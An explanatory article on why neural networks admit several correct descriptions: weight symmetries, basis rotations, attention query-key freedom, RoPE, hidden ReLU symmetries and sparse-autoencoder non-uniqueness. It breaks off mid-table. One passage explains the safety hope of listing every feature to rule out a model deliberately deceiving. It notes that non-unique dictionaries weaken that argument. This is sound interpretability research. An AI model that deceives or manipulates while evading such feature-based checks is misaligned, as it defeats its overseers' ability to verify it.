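# Parameter symmetries, basis freedom and superposition as sources of non-unique descriptions of neural networks

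## When one network has several correct descriptions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Because nobody chooses the weights individually, the computation they carry out is unknown at the outset. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out, and they produce descriptions of the network, such as "this unit responds to French text" or a list of ten thousand internal directions with a label for each.

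A network can have more than one correct description. Two descriptions may list the same parts in a different order, or express the same internal quantities along different axes. They may also list different parts, which is the harder case. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence determines it, apart from stated harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

### Weights and functions

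Write θ for the full list of weights and x for an input, so that the network's output is f(θ, x). Once θ is fixed, a function of x alone remains. An architecture is therefore a map from lists of weights to functions, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, stress that many lists usually lead to the same function. The simplest case is a pair of hidden units that trade places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along. The list of weights is now different, but no input can reveal the swap. A *parameter symmetry* is any change g to the weights with this property:

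f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x.

Let G be a group of changes to the weights, which means that one can chain the changes together and undo them. Zhao and colleagues call the weights identifiable up to G if some change in G turns any list of weights into any other that gives the same function, so that G accounts for all the freedom in choosing weights for that function.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a network's internal directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they count a set of directions as identified when a method recovers them "up to permutation, sign, and scale". The method therefore succeeds even if it returns the directions in a different order, pointing the opposite way, or with different lengths.

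Any such statement depends on the evidence as well as on the harmless changes. More descriptions fit the evidence when it includes only the network's inputs and outputs than when it also includes a record of the network's internal activity.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Much of the vocabulary for describing the later steps comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it only by adding a vector.

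Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another, using its own small space of often 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimensions. The entries that go through the nonlinear function are the *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

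A normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. Two common versions are RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector, and LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and then rescales.

These details determine where individual coordinates are meaningful. A *basis* is the set of axes used to write a vector's coordinates. It is a *privileged basis* if the architecture or training makes its axes behave differently from random directions. The neuron axes are privileged because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such step, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reported that in trained models the residual stream's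 basis is nevertheless privileged to some extent.

### Features and dictionaries

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the network). If two features are present with strengths a and b, the activation contains a times the first direction plus b times the second. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this picture, but it describes "feature" as hard to define, considers three working definitions and advises against choosing one too early. It also shows that small networks can hold more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. The paper calls this *superposition*.

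A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding feature directions that nobody knows in advance. It is a small second network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. The version in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, works in two steps. An encoder takes an activation x, subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Out comes a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero, which is the *sparse code* for that input. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

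x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each d is a direction of length one. The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix and together form the *dictionary*. A *latent* is one unit of the SAE together with its direction.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty), which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE trained this way is a *ReLU SAE*. A *TopK SAE* keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input and needs no penalty. Researchers often grade SAEs by their *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the network's activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

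Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, many different lists of coefficients can rebuild the same activation exactly, and only the requirement that the coefficients be sparse narrows the choice.

A latent might not correspond to a feature of the model, so *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "feature" only for the concept that a latent may represent.

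### Relabelling, changing coordinates and re-cutting

A description of a network can vary at three levels: the weights, the coordinates of the internal vectors, and the parts into which someone divides those vectors. A layer with two dimensions and an activation v = (3, 1) illustrates these differences.

Swapping the two axes turns v into (1, 3). This is *relabelling*, which changes the names of the parts but not the parts themselves. "Neuron 1 has the value 3" becomes "neuron 2 has the value 3", and anyone who knows about the swap can translate every such statement without loss. Dictionaries can be relabelled too. Shuffling the latents of an SAE, with each encoder row and its decoder column moved together, gives a new SAE that computes exactly what the old one did, though comparing their weight matrices entry by entry would suggest that the two are unrelated.

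If we keep v fixed and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the coordinates of v become roughly (2.83, −1.41). This is a *change of coordinates*, which changes the numbers that describe the vector but not the vector itself. Its length is still √10, and its angles to the other vectors in the layer are unchanged. But neither coordinate is 3 any more, so renaming the coordinates can't make "the first coordinate is 3" true again. The network still computes the same function if the next weight matrix compensates for the rotation. In general, we can apply an invertible matrix M to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that multiply them, and the two cancel.

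Finally, keep the original axes and ask which directions v is made of. Two answers are:

(3, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)

(3, 1) = 1·(1, −1) + 2·(1, 1)

This is *re-cutting*, in which the vector and its coordinates stay the same but the parts differ. Both sums are exact. The first contains the direction (1, 1) once and the second contains it twice, so even the amount of a part that both lists share depends on what else is on the list.

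Splitting a vector into parts uses the same arithmetic as changing to slanted axes, but listing the parts also means claiming that the network uses those directions rather than others. A single vector can't settle that claim, because a list containing only (3, 1) would be shorter than either sum. Testing it requires many activations at once and a rule for which lists count as good.

Swapping neurons or rotating the residual stream changes the weights, so each is a parameter symmetry as well as a change of description. Re-cutting does not change the network.

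### Exact equivalence and near-equal fit

Relabelling and a compensated change of coordinates are *exact*. They follow from algebra and preserve the network's output for every input, up to rounding error. Zhao and colleagues also define weaker symmetries, which preserve the output only on a particular batch of data or only on average over a distribution of inputs. Two networks related by one of these weaker symmetries can give different outputs on new data.

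With learned dictionaries, the non-uniqueness is usually approximate. Dictionaries reconstruct activations inexactly, and two of them can have about the same error while decomposing the activations differently. Shi and colleagues state that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to distinguish between rival sets of directions that explain the same data.

A network can have rival lists of parts even when each list fits it exactly. To rule out a loose fit, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations and score every one.

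They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest. Many circuits did so with zero error, and there were often several consistent interpretations of what a single circuit's neurons compute. They then started from a candidate algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions just as the algorithm's variables would. More than one algorithm achieved a perfect score, and a single algorithm achieved it in more than one place in the network. A perfect score on the usual tests therefore does not imply a unique explanation, although these networks had only a handful of neurons and the number of rival explanations may not be the same in a language model.

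*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the corresponding statistical distinction between estimation error and non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation from sources such as finite data and random starting points, and standard statistical methods can handle it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind does not resolve it. Progress requires either narrowing the class of admissible explanations or asking a different kind of question of the network.

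### Why the choice of description matters

Suppose two features lie exactly along the two axes of a layer, so each neuron responds to one feature. Shi and colleagues rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The statement "This neuron represents X" was true before the rotation but is false after it. If the architecture permits the rotation, the statement was about the axes rather than what the network computes.

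Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, turns this into a requirement: a statistic interpreted as a property of the model's function must keep its value under every change of basis that preserves the function. Karasan applied this requirement to parallel analysis, a standard way to decide how many axes of variation in a set of vectors rise above noise. The method shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, which destroys any relation between coordinates, and keeps the components that vary more than the shuffled data do. A rotation doesn't change how much the real components vary, but it changes the individual coordinates and therefore the shuffled data, so the number of components kept can change.

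In a control that isolated this effect, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed while the model's function stayed the same. The counts were used to make yes-or-no judgements about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer, and across five language models a median of 26 per cent of those judgements also changed. A new shuffle without rotation changed none of 1,200 counts.

Similarity measures can fail in the same way. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer of a small network trained on images of digits, and the matrix's inverse to the final readout, which left every prediction unchanged. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an overlap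 of 0.72. This score divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two sets' union, so about eight of every ten neighbours stayed the same. Cain instead reads it as a change in 28 per cent of neighbours. The experiment also relies on a purely linear readout. In a transformer, the normalisation step depends on a vector's length, so a general stretch would disturb it. Rotations would not disturb it, but they also leave every cosine unchanged.

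The larger ambition behind feature dictionaries is a complete list of features. Re-cutting threatens this ambition, but relabelling and rotation do not. When the activations rotate, the feature directions rotate with them and the sparse code stays the same. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features" for safety reasons. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. A capable model will probably have features that represent deception, because it needs them to understand the world. With a full list, however, one might show that no such feature takes part in certain computations.

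Bricken and colleagues described a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which others are built. They stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though similar features in different models inclined them towards the former. Paulo and Belrose identified an assumption behind the hope of finding such a set, that there is a single objective decomposition for SAEs to uncover. They tested it by changing only an SAE's random starting weights, and in their largest case only 30 per cent of the features recurred. They concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

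*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar pragmatic view, on which an explanation is worthwhile if it helps people predict and control a system. This view allows two different dictionaries for one network, as long as both are useful for those purposes. But having two dictionaries is a problem for the safety argument, because a claim about *all* of a model's features needs a list that does not depend on which dictionary someone trained.

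## Changing the weights without changing the function

A change to one set of weights does not affect the network's function if a change to the next set undoes it. The operation between the two sets determines which changes can be undone. In an MLP layer, that operation is nonlinear and allows few kinds of change. In an attention head, the query and key weights are separated only by a multiplication, which allows far more.

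### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

An MLP layer with N neurons computes, apart from a constant, the sum

a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the layer's input, σ is the nonlinear function, and each neuron has incoming weights w, a bias b and outgoing weights a. Swapping neurons only reorders the sum, so we can shuffle the triples (w, b, a) freely. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. In matrix form the rule is

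W_in → P·W_in,  b → P·b,  W_out → W_out·P⁻¹

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that each MLP layer of a transformer has its own P, independent of the others. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. The neurons in one layer can be ordered in 3,072! ways, or about 10^9,381. Across all 12 layers, there are about 10^112,576 possible orderings.

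Replacing P with a rotation would fail, because σ acts on each entry separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0), and then rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, −0.71). If we rotate first, the inputs become roughly (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns these into (0, 0).

ReLU does let positive scale factors through, since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every α > 0. We can therefore multiply everything a neuron reads with by α and divide what it writes by α:

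(w, b, a) → (α·w, α·b, a/α)

With one input and one neuron, for example, 2·ReLU(3x) = 6·ReLU(x), because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this rescaling rule for any activation function with the same property. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lacks the property, so the rule does not apply to its neurons.

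Other activation functions have different symmetries. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of N neurons has 2^N equivalent sign patterns. Llama-style models use SwiGLU layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called "gate" and "up". The neuron applies a smooth nonlinear function to the gate sum, multiplies the result by the up sum, and writes the product along its "down" weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses the resulting symmetry, in which the up weights are multiplied by c, the down weights are divided by c, and the gate weights stay the same. Since the up sum is linear, c can be negative, so whether a SwiGLU neuron's activation is positive or negative on French text is a matter of convention.

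### Splitting a neuron

The same one-neuron example allows a different sort of change:

6·ReLU(x) = 4·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x)

One neuron has become two, which have the same incoming weight and together contribute the same output as the original. Their outgoing weights can be any two numbers that add up to 6, including 10 and −4. This works for every activation function because it relies only on addition.

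Splitting a neuron gives it two counterparts in the new network, whereas a permutation gives each neuron exactly one. After a split, the number of neurons that respond to a given input can rise from one to two, even though the network computes the same function.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes equal functions from different architectures, as in pruning, from equal functions within one fixed architecture. Splitting a neuron changes the architecture if it adds a neuron, but it can also happen in a layer of fixed size if another neuron is idle, meaning that its outgoing weights are zero. One can give the idle neuron the same incoming weights as a working neuron, then transfer any share of the working neuron's outgoing weights to it.

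A spare neuron also makes it possible to reorder the neurons gradually without changing the function at any point, which cannot be done without one. A neuron's output can be shifted little by little to the spare position, which frees its original position for the next neuron. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that, in a tanh network with no redundant neurons, adding one neuron to each layer merges all the permuted copies into one connected set.

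### Queries, keys, values and outputs

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K each turn a stream vector into a short vector of d entries, where d is 64 in GPT-2 small. For a token with stream vector x that looks back at a token with stream vector y, the head computes a score, the dot product of x's query and y's key:

score = (W_Q·x)ᵀ(W_K·y) = xᵀ(W_Qᵀ·W_K)y

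The raised T means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The softmax function turns the scores for all the tokens the head can attend to into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses those weights to average the value vectors W_V·y, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the stream.

Now take any invertible d × d matrix S. Replace W_Q by S·W_Q and W_K by (S⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K. The product inside the score becomes

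(S·W_Q)ᵀ·(S⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K = W_Qᵀ·Sᵀ·(Sᵀ)⁻¹·W_K = W_Qᵀ·W_K

so every score stays the same for every input. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that if the queries and keys have biases, the same two matrices must multiply those as well.

On the value side, each token y contributes its attention weight times W_O·W_V·y. For any invertible T, we can replace W_V with T·W_V and W_O with W_O·T⁻¹ without changing this contribution. We can choose T independently of S, because a head's value dimensions are separate from its query dimensions.

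These are the only such changes if the matrices have full rank, meaning that none of the d dimensions is a combination of the others. Suppose two query-key pairs have the same product. The columns of W_Qᵀ span the same space as the columns of the product, so the two query matrices span the same space and some invertible S turns one into the other. The key matrices must then differ by (S⁻¹)ᵀ for the products to match. The two products, W_Qᵀ·W_K and W_O·W_V, therefore stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues named them the QK and OV circuits. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes describing attention through these products from the start.

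A head with two dimensions and a two-dimensional stream makes the cancellation visible. Let W_Q have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let W_K have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their product W_Qᵀ·W_K has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). Choose the S with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for which (S⁻¹)ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The new query matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 2), the new key matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (−3, 1), and their product is the same as before. Here is what happens when a token with stream vector (1, 1) looks back at a token with stream vector (1, 2):

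| | Original weights | Weights after S |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Key | (3, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Contribution of dimension 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Contribution of dimension 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Score | 7 | 7 |

The second dimension raises the score with the original weights and lowers it after S is applied. Deleting that dimension would change the score from 7 to 3 in the original head and from 7 to 9 in the transformed one.

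Some treatments of attention allow less freedom than this. Zhang and colleagues consider only rotations. François and Ravera allow any invertible matrix on the value side but only rotations (and reflections) on the query-key side. They apply the same matrix S to queries and keys, which leaves their dot products unchanged only if S preserves lengths and angles. The head does not require the same S for both. Rotations of a 64-dimensional space have 2,016 degrees of freedom, while invertible 64 × 64 matrices have 4,096.

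### Counting the freedom

Each head has d² free dimensions for S and another d² for T. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) with d = 64, which gives 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 free dimensions. This is just under one per cent of its 124 million parameters and 1/24 of its attention weights. The second fraction agrees with Morrow's general formula of 1/(2H) for H heads of the usual size. A single head as wide as the stream would have half of its weights undetermined in this sense.

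These free dimensions are not particular weights that could be deleted. Sidharth SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, considers using one matrix for both queries and keys. This would halve the number of query and key parameters, but it would also make the scores before softmax symmetric, so the score from token A to token B would equal the score from B to A, and no token's score with itself could be negative. In a GPT-2 small head, the redundancy is 4,096 dimensions among 98,304 query and key weights, far less than the half that sharing a matrix would remove.

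Biases add a little more freedom. Morrow points out that a key bias has no effect, because it shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias adds only a constant to the output, because the attention weights sum to one, and the output bias can supply the same constant. In GPT-2 small, the key and value biases add another 18,432 free parameters.

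### Rotary position encoding

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to give attention information about word order. RoPE groups the d entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two positions matters:

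score = (W_Q·x)ᵀ·R(m)·(W_K·y)

Here m is the distance between the tokens and R(m) is the combined rotation for that distance. R(m) now separates Sᵀ from (Sᵀ)⁻¹, so they cancel only if Sᵀ·R(m) = R(m)·Sᵀ, and this must hold for every distance m.

An S that mixes two pairs does not commute with RoPE's rotations, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. Within one pair, the invertible matrices that commute with the rotations are those that rotate the plane and scale it equally in all directions, so each has two free parameters, an angle and a scale factor. The d/2 pairs have d free parameters in total, so the query-key freedom of a 64-dimensional head falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output freedom remains d² because RoPE does not rotate the values.

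Many newer models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix. Those heads must then share one S as well, which reduces the freedom further.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that attention has no further symmetries of this kind under stated conditions. ("Gauge symmetry" is the physicist's term for a change of description that has no observable effect.) For h heads without RoPE, they find the group

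((GL(d_k))ʰ × (GL(d_v))ʰ) ⋊ S_h

GL(d_k) is the set of invertible matrices for one head's queries and keys, GL(d_v) is the same for its values and outputs, and S_h is the set of h! orderings of the heads. With RoPE, the set of allowed query-key transformations for each head typically shrinks to d_k/2 nonzero complex numbers, each encoding an angle and a scale factor.

The proof has to rule out changes that alter a head's attention weights and compensate elsewhere. Wang and Wang show that any symmetry must preserve the attention weights, apart from the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent. They assume that the projection matrices have full column rank and that the heads satisfy a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. Some such assumption is necessary because a head whose value weights are all zero can have any query and key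 weights without affecting the output.

They also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes outside it produced large errors. Such tests can rule out only the changes that someone tries, so the claim of completeness depends on the proof. The formula describes attention weights, but the neurons in the MLP layers can also be reordered, and the whole residual stream can be rotated where the normalisation step permits it.

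### When no other symmetries exist

An architecture may have symmetries beyond the ones we know. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under three conditions, any network of the same size that computes the same function differs only by a permutation and sign flips. The conditions are that no neuron has zero outgoing weights, no neuron has a constant input, and no two neurons have inputs that are equal or exactly opposite. Each condition rules out another way to change the weights without changing the function. A neuron with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights, a neuron with a constant input only duplicates the output bias, and outgoing weight can be shifted between two neurons with equal or opposite inputs, as in the splitting example.

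Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended the result to deep tanh networks. They require the biases in a layer to be nonzero and to differ in absolute value. The weights must also be nonzero, and the ratio between the weights from one neuron to two neurons in the next layer must not be a fraction with a small denominator. Random weights satisfy these conditions with probability one. The function then determines even the number of layers and neurons. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), similar results exist for sigmoid and some polynomial activation functions.

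The ReLU case is harder because ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. The neurons ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every x, yet no rescaling turns one into the other. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the term *hidden symmetry* for changes, other than permutations and positive scalings, that preserve the function.

Networks with one hidden layer now have a full classification. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that once we set aside elementary cases such as idle and duplicate neurons, only one further class of symmetries remains. It comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The following two networks compute the same function of x₁ and x₂:

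ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

We can check that the two lines are equal by subtracting the lower from the upper. By the identity, the three pairs of neurons contribute (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4, and the constants contribute +4, so the difference is zero.

This is worse than a permutation for anyone who interprets neurons, because each neuron in one network is active exactly where its counterpart in the other is inactive. A statement such as "this neuron detects that x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2" becomes its opposite. However, the example depends on the directions (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) adding up to exactly zero, and almost any small change to the weights would break that. Ramakrishnan proves that any given weights can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to leave no freedom beyond permutation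 and scaling.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and co-workers showed in 2020 that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has only permutation and scaling symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Ramakrishnan's three neurons have three different boundaries, but the network still has a hidden symmetry, so different boundaries are not enough to rule one out. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) instead describes the Petzka result as a complete characterisation that includes redundancies beyond permutation and scaling. Ramakrishnan's network also satisfies the conditions of a lemma by Grigsby and her co-authors that would have ruled out the hidden symmetry.

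For deeper ReLU networks, Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 how to recover the weights from the geometry of the function. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each. First-layer neurons produce flat boundaries, while a boundary from a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier one, and the weight between the two neurons can be calculated from the angle of the bend. The method determines the weights up to permutation and scaling, but only if the function changes slope at every boundary and the boundaries of connected neurons cross.

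Other theorems prove that such well-behaved weights exist. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer. They found an open set of weights with no hidden symmetries, meaning that any small enough change to weights in the set stays in the set. Their guarantee compares a network only with networks that have generic weights, so it doesn't cover exceptional weights. Grigsby and colleagues proved that weights without hidden symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar removed most of these restrictions. For every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer, they found an open set of weights that the function determines among all possible weights, up to permutation and scaling. The functions of such an architecture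 can therefore vary in as many independent directions as there are parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change the function.

An open set may still be a small part of parameter space. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues indicate that the probability that a randomly initialised network has no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider. Removing superfluous neurons does not always eliminate hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks in which no neuron is superfluous but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function, and these networks also fill an open set. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) traces part of this redundancy to interactions between layers. It fully describes the symmetries of generic three-layer networks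 with a bottleneck, and shows that checking deeper networks one pair of layers at a time is not enough to determine whether two of them are equivalent.

A deep ReLU network's function may not determine its weights, even up to the order and scale of its neurons, so researchers studying a trained model need to know which measurements depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

### Which measurements change

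Permutation only relabels the neurons, and a rescaled neuron still responds to the same inputs, in the same order of strength.

The networks 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) compute the same function, but their weights differ in size. The squares of the weights add up to 13 in the first and 37 in the second. The gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a weight changes, also differ. At x = 1, the gradients for the outgoing and incoming weights are 3 and 2 in the first network, and 1 and 6 in the second. Someone who takes a large gradient as a sign of importance would therefore pick the outgoing weight in the first network and the incoming weight in the second.

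Researchers use gradients to decide, for instance, which attention heads to remove from a model. Kim considers multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c. This preserves the function, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c, so a large or small enough c can make the head's combined gradient score as high as one likes. Kim proves that if the heads have independent scales and nonzero gradients, one can produce any ranking of them by choosing the scales.

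The main experiments were 66 tests of rescaling on single attention layers, in models for GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Rescaling changed no predicted labels, but in the median test only one of the three heads ranked most important by gradient stayed in the top three. Some methods for training on private data shrink an example's gradient if its size exceeds a threshold. In the median test, rescaling reversed the decision whether to shrink for 20.8 per cent of examples.

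Kim then removed the 15 per cent of heads with the lowest gradient scores across whole models. The largest difference between original and rescaled versions in 14 such tests came from ELECTRA, here trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. Before pruning, the two versions made identical predictions, but their rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, the original version was 50.92 per cent accurate, about what guessing would give, and the rescaled version was 94.84 per cent accurate.

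Kim chose the scales in these tests, and those in ordinary models are less extreme. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weights. Milder rescaling also changed the top-ranked heads less. Over 324 tests on one model, the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.787 with mild scales and 0.512 with aggressive ones. In practice, though, some model compression methods deliberately shift scale from one matrix to another, and a gradient ranking computed afterwards depends on the resulting scales.

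Three remedies gave identical top-three heads in all 66 tests. The first removes each head in turn and measures the effect on the output. The second balances the paired matrices before computing gradients. The third multiplies the size of each gradient by the size of its weights, so that c and 1/c cancel. In the one-neuron example, this product is 6 for both weights in both versions. Kim notes that after balancing, both versions lose the same heads, but losing them can still harm accuracy.

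These remedies deal with scale factors. The general matrix S also mixes a head's dimensions, so the function alone does not determine how important a single dimension is, such as query dimension 5. For products of two matrices of this kind, Kim derives a gradient score that stays the same under every invertible S, but it scores the product as a whole rather than individual dimensions.

One can still choose a standard set of axes. Morrow does this with the singular value decomposition of the query-key product, which writes the product as a sum of components, each with a query direction, a key direction and a strength. If the strengths are all different, only the order and signs of the components are undetermined. These axes are reproducible, but they follow from a mathematical rule, and each one need not correspond to a single meaningful property of the head. RoPE already fixes the plane of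 each rotating pair of dimensions. A single query dimension still has no meaning of its own, because the axes within its plane can be rotated, but a statement about what a whole pair responds to stays true under every allowed S.

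## Rotating the residual stream

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues describe a rotation of the residual stream that must be applied to every layer at once. They leave out the normalisation step on the grounds that it can be merged into neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale factor. A full proof has to include normalisation because it limits which changes of coordinates are allowed.

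### The proof for RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a stream vector x by the root mean square of its entries, r(x), and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain:

RMSNorm(x) = diag(g)·x / r(x), where r(x) = √(‖x‖²/D + ε)

Here D is the number of dimensions, diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network always multiplies the result by some reading matrix W_in next, so we can store W_in·diag(g) as the new reading matrix and set every gain to 1. This is called folding the gain. The unembedding matrix U, which turns the final stream vector into a score for each token, absorbs the last gain in the same way. The normalisation step then reduces to N(x) = x/r(x).

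Now take an orthogonal matrix Q, which means that QᵀQ is the identity. Such matrices are the rotations and reflections. Multiply everything that enters the stream by Q, and everything that reads from it by Qᵀ:

E → Q·E, W_out → Q·W_out, b_out → Q·b_out

W_in → W_in·Qᵀ, U → U·Qᵀ

E holds the token embeddings, and b_out is the bias a layer adds when it writes. We can follow one token through the new network:

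1. The stream starts at Qx instead of x.
2. Its length is the same, since ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². So r(Qx) = r(x), and N(Qx) = Q·N(x).
3. The layer reads W_in·Qᵀ·Q·N(x) = W_in·N(x). Its neurons or attention heads receive exactly the numbers they received before, and produce the same result h.
4. The layer adds Q·(W_out·h + b_out), so the stream becomes Q·(x + W_out·h + b_out), which is the old stream multiplied by Q.
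5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat in every layer. At the end, U·Qᵀ·Q·N(x) = U·N(x), and the token scores are unchanged.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this and named the property computational invariance. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation. Otherwise a layer would add a vector written in one set of axes to a stream written in another.

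The proof uses only QᵀQ = I, which a tall rectangular matrix can also satisfy. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such matrices to embed a model's residual stream in a wider one without changing the function the model computes, so that function does not determine even the number of coordinates in the stream.

### A feature spread over two axes

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a feature, "the text is French", lies along the first axis. A French token has the stream vector (2, 0). One ReLU neuron reads the stream with weights (3, 1) and writes along (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees turns a vector (a, b) into roughly 0.71·(a − b, a + b), which gives these values:

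| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Root mean square | 1.41 | 1.41 |
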